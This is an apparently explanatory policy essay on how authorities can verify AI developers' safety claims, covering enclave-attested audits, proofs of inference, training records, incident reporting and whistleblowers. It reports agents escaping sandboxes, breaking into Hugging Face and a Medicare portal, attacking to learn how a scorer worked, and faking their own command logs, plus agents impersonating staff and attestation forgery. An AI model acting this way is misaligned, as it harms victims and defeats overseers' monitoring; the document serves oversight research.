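A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which works like a hash, and then attaches a proof to an answer. The proof lets a checker verify that the answer came from those weights without seeing them.

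This is possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a company claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether

*A × (B × r) = C × r*

For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong *C* would almost certainly fail the check. A language model's calculations consist largely of multiplying such tables. Real proof systems build on similar random checks, cover the model's other calculations too, and hide the weights.

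### An attested test, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine hashes and enclaves to test a model when the developer won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its questions. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of dangerous requests. The check would go like this:

1. The auditor and the authority agree on a test program and a set of questions, and the authority records the hash of each.
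2. An enclave starts from a published base program and creates an encryption key. The chip signs an attestation that identifies both.
3. The developer and the auditor check this attestation, which assures them that only the enclave can decrypt what they send. The developer then sends its encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
4. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their hashes and runs the test.
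5. The test program outputs a single overall result, say 0.4%.
6. The chip signs a second attestation, which ties this result to the hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions. The enclave publishes it in a public log.
7. An official checks the signature, compares the hashes with those on file and reads the result.

Simple software can do the official's part in seconds. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train its model on them. Because the auditor has to send the test to each new enclave, it can also count the runs and notice if the developer repeats the test until the model scores well.

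The same method can link the test to the model that customers use. A second enclave loads the model, stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log, and signs each answer. Customers would then have confirmation that they are using the tested model. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine AI companies offered this.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

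The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs these models, so it produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a GPU. That is about 48 times as much, although the paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches the cost on an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

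Speed is a bigger obstacle than price. On the prototype, a test with 3,000 answers of 300 tokens each would cost about $52 but take nearly six days, and frontier models are far larger than the model it used.

The researchers also had to compress the model to fit the enclave's limited memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU, though other settings also differed. An enclave can attest that a compressed model came from the full one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike, so the full model might pass a test of weapons skills that the compressed one fails.

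In 2025 Nvidia's H100 GPUs supported enclaves, but Schnabl and colleagues noted that an enclave could not span several GPUs, which the largest models need. Nvidia has since announced systems that protect a whole rack of chips. Developers have their own reasons to adopt this hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data.

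### Proving which model wrote an answer

Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on a chip vendor, but until recently they were far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, and found that it took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prototype can handle Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar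 qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system for models with around 30 billion parameters. It accepts longer texts than FlashProve but does not fully hide the weights.

| System | Largest model in these tests | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Time to check it | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
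| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 19 MB | 17–21 seconds | Yes |

FlashProve uses roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. Few companies would use that much for every customer, but a checking body needs proofs for only a sample of requests. At the reported speed, one GPU could prove 3,000 requests in under eight hours, and an ordinary 24-thread processor could check them in about 14 hours.

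The main difficulty is that FlashProve does not prove the calculation AI services normally perform. Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary slightly between machines. FlashProve uses a whole-number version of the model, so the result is always the same. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with this version's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position. An exact check would therefore have rejected all 192, even though nobody had swapped the model. A looser check accepts some deviations, but this also gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat.

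FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, and it can't check the random choices that most chatbots make between likely words. By default, a proof covers only one token of the reply. Ticong notes that Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But its whole-number model picked the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, so a developer would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers. The proofs also leak information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. He recommends the current version for open models.

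In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove replies from ordinary commercial services without a whole-number substitute, and to check each proof in about 10 milliseconds. If this holds up, it would remove the biggest obstacle. But the paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, so an authority should wait until someone else has tried to break the system before relying on it.

Checking only random parts of the calculation takes less computing. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to every step in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a sample, which the client checks in about 12 milliseconds. The assurance is weaker because the sample may miss a small change. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied a related method to a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in one run.

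Participants at a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* says this is feasible with current methods and would let an auditor see whether earlier test results still apply.

### Records of training and computing use

Training is harder to prove than a single answer because it can take months on thousands of chips. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested zero-knowledge proofs of training outcomes for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The proof for the largest model took about 131 seconds, but for a challenge of only 512 tokens.

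A more practical approach is to keep hashed records during training and repeat random parts of the work afterwards. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model (train it further) on their data. AFTune divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. The company saves the model's state at the edges of each block and sends the customer hashes of these saved states. After training, the customer picks some blocks, and an enclave repeats them and compares the results.

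If the company falsified *k* blocks and the customer checks a random share *s* of all blocks, the chance of catching it is roughly

*1 − (1 − s)ᵏ*

Like repeat checks on auditors, AFTune is best at detecting widespread cheating. Checking ten of 1,000 blocks gives about a 65% chance of finding a false one if 100 are false, but a 1% chance if only one is. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of exposing a company that skipped half the training steps. If the company altered a fifth of the weights at one step, checking 30% would expose it only about half the time.

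The records added 11–36% to the training time of models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They took up 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so storage could become a serious problem for a frontier model. In this design, the customer chooses the data and settings. An authority that checked a frontier developer this way could confirm that the company used the data and settings it declared, but would still need an expert to judge those choices.

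Records of computing use can also support a claim that a company did *not* train a large model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could account for everything its data centres ran and show that the total matches their capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a version in which certificates state how much computing each task used. A checker who knows how many chips the company has, and that they ran almost continuously, will notice if certificates are missing.

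A clerk could do the arithmetic. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At a plausible 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, that is about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Suppose the certificates cover 6.9 million chip-hours. The missing 4% could supply only about a twenty-fifth of the computing needed to reach the EU threshold, although that may be enough to fine-tune an existing model to do something dangerous. At a company with 500,000 such chips, a missing 4% would be enough to train two new models at the threshold. The largest developers would therefore have to account for their computing much more precisely.

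A company could also label a secret training run as customer traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a company could disguise the real model or data as harmless input and output, so a checker can't rely only on what enters and leaves the computers.

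Chipmakers or data centres would first have to build these certificates into their systems. Until then, an authority can only roughly check a developer's claims against cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity use.

Signed training records are easier to introduce but prove less. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign statements about their data, code and computing equipment and tie them to the hash of the released model. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement may have been false from the start. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reduces this problem with a system that creates the record itself as it runs the training. So far, it works only for simple models that work with tables and images.

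### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid signature does not show whether the test measures the danger. If the grading program counts every polite answer as harmless, the chip will sign the wrong score. It will also sign a misleading score if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, a weakness that Seth and Sankarapu see in all behavioural testing.

The proof also applies only to the files that the hash covers. If Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights, a hash of those weights can't distinguish Fable, the public version, from Mythos, which lacks the cybersecurity filters. An attestation for Fable would also have to cover the filters, their settings and the system prompt. It still wouldn't show whether the company had trained another model elsewhere. Records of computing use help detect such a model only if the authority knows about every data centre, including rented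 ones abroad.

Enclaves depend on the chip vendor, and the owner of the computer may be the party with a reason to cheat. Schnabl and colleagues counted on encrypted memory to stop physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted the keys that sign Intel's attestations. An attacker with those keys could forge attestations. A developer with its own data centre could do the same in private, so an important test should run on a machine that the developer can't physically reach.

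The vendor may also have an interest in the result. Amazon makes the Nitro hardware and is a major investor in Anthropic, while Google designs chips for its own models. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several vendors' hardware, so that the authority can choose which attestation to trust. This makes forgery harder but a leak more likely, because a flaw in any enclave could expose the model.

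Finally, somebody has to inspect the software. FlashProve comes with security proofs in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. But Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the program people run all describe the same system. Help Net Security notes that an expert still has to read the Lean statements by hand, and that the program that generates the proofs has no such formal guarantee.

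### How much expertise this saves

An attested test lets an official compare codes instead of making a technical judgement. But before the first test, experts have to choose the questions, inspect the grading program and the enclave's base program, and decide which files the hash must cover. They also have to withdraw trust in a chip when someone finds a flaw in it. Several authorities could share this work.

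An authority saves the most expert work when it can repeat the same check many times. Tests of which model is running could stay useful for years, but tests of dangerous abilities go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's retirement of CyberGym showed. Experts must then design each replacement. Work that depends on improvisation, such as METR's three-week attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitoring, doesn't fit into a fixed program.

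An authority without engineers can start with hashes, which need no special hardware. It could ask developers to file hashes of a model's weights, filters and system prompt when they test it and again when they release it. A clerk can check whether the hashes match and, if they don't, ask what changed. Developers could also file a daily hash of their test and incident logs. A developer could still leave an event out on the day it happened, but if it rewrote the log later, a lawyer who obtained the file could prove it.

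## Whistleblowers, incidents and other information from outside the report

If a developer leaves an incident out of its log, the checking body has to hear about it from someone else, such as an employee, the victim, a journalist, a supplier or a rival. In 2026 these people had a lot to report, because AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training broke into other organisations' computers.

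### Three sets of break-ins

In the table below, the dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives most of the dates for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Anadolu Agency reported the third case in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

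| Break-in | When (2026) | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | Who heard of it, and when | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which announced an intrusion on 16 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July | Apparently not in California; unclear in the EU |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, in a later search of its records | By 12 August | Services Australia on 10 September; the prime minister's office nine days later; the public by 24 September | Not in Australia |
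| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic made the announcement | By 30 July | The public on 30 July | Apparently not in California |

The Medicare case shows that a victim may not notice a break-in. OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and took both public and non-public data. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, learned of this almost three months later. OpenAI had found the break-in while reviewing old training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

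OpenAI then took about four weeks to send an email, which went to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later and needed until 15 September to confirm the flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notifying was at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A 15-day deadline like California's would have expired on 27 August, and a 72-hour one like New York's on 15 August. The law would also have to name the office that receives reports, or they could again end up in a public inbox.

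Services Australia could confirm on its own computers that the flaw existed. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agency can check that claim only if the portal's logs from June still exist and are detailed enough. A victim's logs are valuable because the developer did not select them, so a checking body should ask victims to preserve their logs as soon as it hears of a break-in.

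Somebody also has to start the official process. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The federal police later told parliament that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

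### How OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, in sandboxes without internet access. But they could all reach Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. They used it first to exchange messages and then to reach the internet.

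In its technical report, OpenAI describes three earlier occasions on which its staff saw signs of trouble:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
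- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made Artifactory crash, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later.

The agents soon found another flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that serve Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

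On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

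The match between the two companies' records is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Once both companies had their lists, finding the match required little more than comparing them. A checking body could do the same by collecting incident reports from victims as well as developers and looking for matching dates, accounts and server names.

### Two reports on the same attack

OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, and took no payment.

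OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover and agreed seven questions with them. The agreement excluded the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's response and the way the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except where they noted it.

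They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the models' raw reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts for signs of intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 that a simple search for use of the message board had found, including some from the first set. To find out what was still missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. An official without engineering skills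 could use this method on simpler records by picking random alarms from a monitoring log and looking for each one in the incident file.

The two reports agree on the main events: agents set up the board on 8 July, found working Hugging Face credentials online on 10 July and used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. But Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. Both reports also rely mainly on OpenAI's records.

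The outside investigation added the scale of the attack. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI writes that agents expected Hugging Face to have models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already forge the answers. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, because the agents believed it would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Keeping the answers off the internet would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

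Some agents also learned to fake their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples were small, obvious experiments, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out others that were better hidden. Anyone who relies on an agent's log should therefore ask whether the agent could have altered it.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt given to the agents. The report also contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's account of the attack includes specific lines. Wijk and colleagues supply some of the missing detail, reporting that each agent was instructed to use one particular security flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The approved approach was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the target programs.

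The outside investigation has a serious weakness of its own. Its three investigators had far too much material to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, at a computing cost of about $400,000. The same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. Its analysis contained errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the model might have lied without the investigators noticing.

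The outside evidence for OpenAI's account is therefore uneven:

| What OpenAI reports | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|
| Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own records, and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined |
| The agents coordinated on a message board | The board's entries, which Wijk and colleagues compared with the transcripts |
| The agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory | OpenAI writes that JFrog, which makes Artifactory, helped to reproduce them |
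| OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack before 20 July | Its enquiry as a customer on 17 July fits this but does not prove it |
| Staff saw an earlier alert and let the test continue | None from Wijk and colleagues, who did not examine the response |
| New controls will make a repeat less likely | None from Wijk and colleagues, for the same reason |

OpenAI had little reason to invent the alert of 27 June, since the story makes the company look bad. Its claims about new controls deserve more doubt, because they reassure customers and regulators. According to The Decoder, METR proposes full investigations in which outsiders try to trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the causes. These investigations could take weeks or months.

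### What counts as an incident

Politico reported that the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's disclosure rules. That makes sense, because most kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm. Loss of control of a model, or the theft or alteration of its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but neither report on Hugging Face describes an injury or a catastrophe.

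SB 53 has one more category, which requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that agents that faked their transcripts fit this description. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, as Wijk and colleagues found in the agents' reasoning, and that the rise in catastrophic risk is a matter of opinion. An office without engineers would struggle to settle the dispute.

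In September Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Australia may go further. Its government accepted a recommendation to consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" by a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Another recommendation covers near misses. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

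The EU AI Act mostly defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice also commits its signatories to reporting, within five days, serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models. It is unclear how far these duties apply to an unreleased research model that attacks another company during a test.

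Definitions based on harm are hard to apply because it may take weeks to learn how much harm a break-in caused. A simpler trigger would be that a model used someone else's computer or account without permission, which a lawyer can usually judge from the facts. It would have covered an event on 26 May, more than six weeks before the main attack, when OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. However, OpenAI may not have known about this until its later investigation, and no definition helps if the developer hasn't noticed the event.

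This trigger would also miss dangerous behaviour that stays on the developer's own computers, such as the agents' takeover of Artifactory in June. Near-miss reports could cover those cases. They would produce more paperwork, but a small office could at least count the reports and ask why one developer filed far fewer than another.

A victim can sometimes report an incident that the developer does not. SB 53 requires Cal OES to provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. The narrow definition of such incidents applies to the public's reports too, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to guess whether its case qualified.

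### Who can speak up from inside

OpenAI employees saw the warning signs weeks before any outsider did. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

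The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk.

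At OpenAI, the engineers who kept Artifactory running might have been the first to notice agents misusing it, but their work probably doesn't count as a safety job under the act. Even a safety researcher would have needed to connect some odd messages to a possible catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of state or federal law, and breaking into computers is often a crime. It gives much less help to someone who reports conduct that is dangerous but legal.

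The EU AI Office has whistleblower and complaint tools, with measures to keep submissions confidential, according to Verdict. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act, including contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees. However, many of the people who know what happened in American developers' tests work in California, where EU employment protections are hard to enforce.

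Britain's whistleblowing law makes it easier for workers to claim protection if they take a concern to a "prescribed person", an official body on a government list, than to most other outsiders. The list includes the Information Commissioner and the Financial Conduct Authority, but in 2025 it did not include the AI Security Institute, which probably has more staff able to understand a disclosure about a frontier model than any other British public body. Britain also has no law specifically on frontier AI, so to qualify for protection a worker might have to argue that the model endangered somebody's health or safety.

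Contracts can discourage people from speaking out even where the law protects them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who later complained about developers' bargaining power over evaluators, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms soon after the story appeared. A checking body can ask developers for their standard employment and exit agreements, which its lawyers can read without help from engineers.

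### What an office without engineers can do with a tip

A tip is most useful when it points to a record. Suppose an employee writes that the company tested a model for biological weapons capabilities four times and published only the lowest score. A lawyer with the power to demand documents can get the list of runs and compare it with the system card. If the employee writes instead that the test was too easy, the lawyer knows what to ask but still has to find a specialist who can answer.

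General warnings are harder to use. CalMatters reports that a researcher caused a panic in September when he resigned from Anthropic and warned that the technology could "kill all humans". An investigator can't tell from that warning alone which document to request. The office could invite such a person to an interview and ask what he saw, when, and who else was there.

The office may also be unable to tell whether an informant has misunderstood the evidence or seen only part of it. An employee might know that a safeguard failed on Monday but not that a colleague fixed it on Tuesday. The office should treat the tip as a reason to demand records, but it has to protect the informant when it does. If only three people worked on a test, a request for that test's records alone could expose the informant, so it would be safer to request the records of every test of the same kind over the past year.

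Even a small chance of a tip can deter a false report. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 employees know that the company has hidden a bad result, and that each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

*1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%*

With only five such employees, the chance of a tip falls to about 10%. In the earlier example of a developer that gains $50 million from a false report and faces an EU fine of $600 million, the chance of punishment has to exceed about 8% to deter the false report. Five potential informants would be just enough, if the authority acted on every tip and could prove its case. This is a strong argument for protecting contractors and engineers outside the safety team, since doing so increases the number of people who might speak up.

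Rival companies have the engineers that a weak office lacks, and a commercial reason to look for faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate, so the office should check their claims as it would any others. Under the EU AI Act, companies that build products on another developer's model can lodge formal complaints about that developer. Suppliers may learn of a problem before the public does. OpenAI told JFrog about one of the flaws in JFrog's Artifactory software on 6 July, ten days before the public heard of any intrusion.

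Journalists and politicians can uncover information that officials haven't disclosed. ABC News obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia. A senator's request then led the government to release almost 100 pages of messages, which revealed delays by the Australian government as well as OpenAI. These documents are fairly easy to read because they are about who told whom and when.

Australia plans to let its new regulator impose large penalties, while the country's AI Safety Institute tests the models. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked who would do the technical work: "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Even when a tip identifies the right files, a regulator still needs technical staff to examine them.

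### If only companies that report are punished

All these sources are better at revealing break-ins than bad safety tests, because a break-in has a victim who may notice it. An overstated test result may never hurt anyone outside the company, and if it does, the evidence comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in because it searched its old records. If it hadn't, it would have had nothing to report, and its chief strategy officer would not have had to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also favours companies that avoid discovering any. One remedy is to require companies to search. OpenAI told the inquiry that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. A checking body could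 ask every developer to cover the same period and state what share of its tests it had examined.

A company that knows of an incident may weigh the downsides of reporting it against the likely penalty for hiding it. The authority can make reporting more attractive by protecting informants, punishing concealment more severely, or reducing the downsides of honest reporting.

Australia is considering the last of these. The review recommended exploring protection for timely disclosures, modelled on the country's "limited use" rules. These restrict how the government can use information that a company shares about a cyberattack, so that the company's disclosure isn't used as evidence to punish it. Under a similar scheme in American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

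Without the exceptions, a company could gain immunity by reporting everything. An authority can promise not to use the company's report but still act on evidence from elsewhere. A weak authority gives up more than a strong one by making this promise, because the report may be its only evidence. It should therefore limit the promise to prompt and complete reports, and withdraw the promise if a victim or employee later reveals something the company left out.

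The Australian review also suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A company would be liable if it had not taken reasonable steps, which could make ignorance a poor defence and so give companies less reason to avoid looking for problems. But a court would need experts to decide which steps were reasonable, and the threat of prosecution might make employees more reluctant to write down their concerns.

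Developers may be more open about an incident if they expect the other party to publish an account of it. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October in which Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for hidden pages, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Both organisations later published accounts on the same day, although no law required it. Neely attributes this to the certainty that the other party would publish. That can work only if the victim knows what happened, which Services Australia did not. A law could create the same pressure by making developers notify the victim and the authority at the same time, so that the two can compare what the developer told them.

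## Which decisions can rest on an unverified report

Most claims in a safety report involve no victim and have no second account to compare them with, and an authority often has to act before anyone can check them. How much it should believe an unchecked report depends mainly on whether a developer with a dangerous model would also have reported that it was safe. If so, the authority learns very little from the report.

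### How far a report of "safe" should change a reader's mind

Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that 80 of 100 new models are safe. All 80 developers with safe models report "safe". So do 18 of the 20 with unsafe models, some because they are lying and others because their tests missed the danger. The authority receives 98 reports of "safe", of which 80 are true. A report of "safe" should therefore raise its confidence in a model from 80% to about 82%.

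If a check catches 70% of the false reports, an average of 5.4 of the 18 get through, so 80 of the remaining 85.4 reports are true, or about 94%.

The general rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, is easiest to apply to odds:

*odds after the report = odds before × (share of safe developers who report "safe" ÷ share of unsafe ones who do)*

The odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of safety. Without a check, 90% of unsafe developers get away with reporting "safe", so the authority multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.9 and gets 4.4 to 1. With the check, only 27% do, so it multiplies by 1 ÷ 0.27 and gets almost 15 to 1. Large fines can have the same effect if they deter enough developers from lying, but they do little when an honest developer's tests miss the danger.

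Whether 82% is enough depends on how the harm from allowing an unsafe model compares with the good from allowing a safe one. If the harm is *k* times as large, the authority should allow a model only if its confidence that the model is safe is above *k* ÷ (*k* + 1).

| Harm of a wrong approval, compared with the benefit of a right one (*k*) | Confidence needed | No report (80%) | Unchecked report (82%) | Checked report (94%) |
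|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 75% | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 10 times | 91% | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The unchecked report changes the decision only if the harm is between 4 and 4.4 times the benefit. Outside that range, the authority could nearly always have decided without reading it. If a catastrophe is possible, even the checked report isn't enough to base the decision on.

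The example assumes that the check never flags a safe model, which is slightly optimistic. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the honest reports, confidence in the unflagged reports would still be 93%, but about two in five of the accused developers would be innocent. A 70% detection rate may also be optimistic for some claims. NPR quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research as saying that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

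### Why an admission of danger tells more

Two of the 100 developers report that their models are dangerous. Since no safe developer does so in this example, the authority can be certain that both are right. Real developers sometimes raise a false alarm out of caution. But even if 1% of the safe ones did, about 71% of the models reported as dangerous would be dangerous, compared with 20% of all models. An admission therefore raises the authority's estimate of the danger by about 50 percentage points, while a reassurance lowers it by about two.

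The difference arises because any developer can easily claim that its model is safe, while admitting danger can delay a release, trigger expensive safeguards or give a future plaintiff something to quote. A developer with a safe model therefore has little reason to claim that it is dangerous.

This reasoning is weaker when admitting danger is good publicity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincere about AI's risks, but points out that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may take a warning about a model's power as a sign of future revenue. An official can allow for this by asking what the company gave up by making the admission. A company gives up much less by publishing a warning in a blog post than by keeping a finished product off the market.

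### When a developer measures its own threshold

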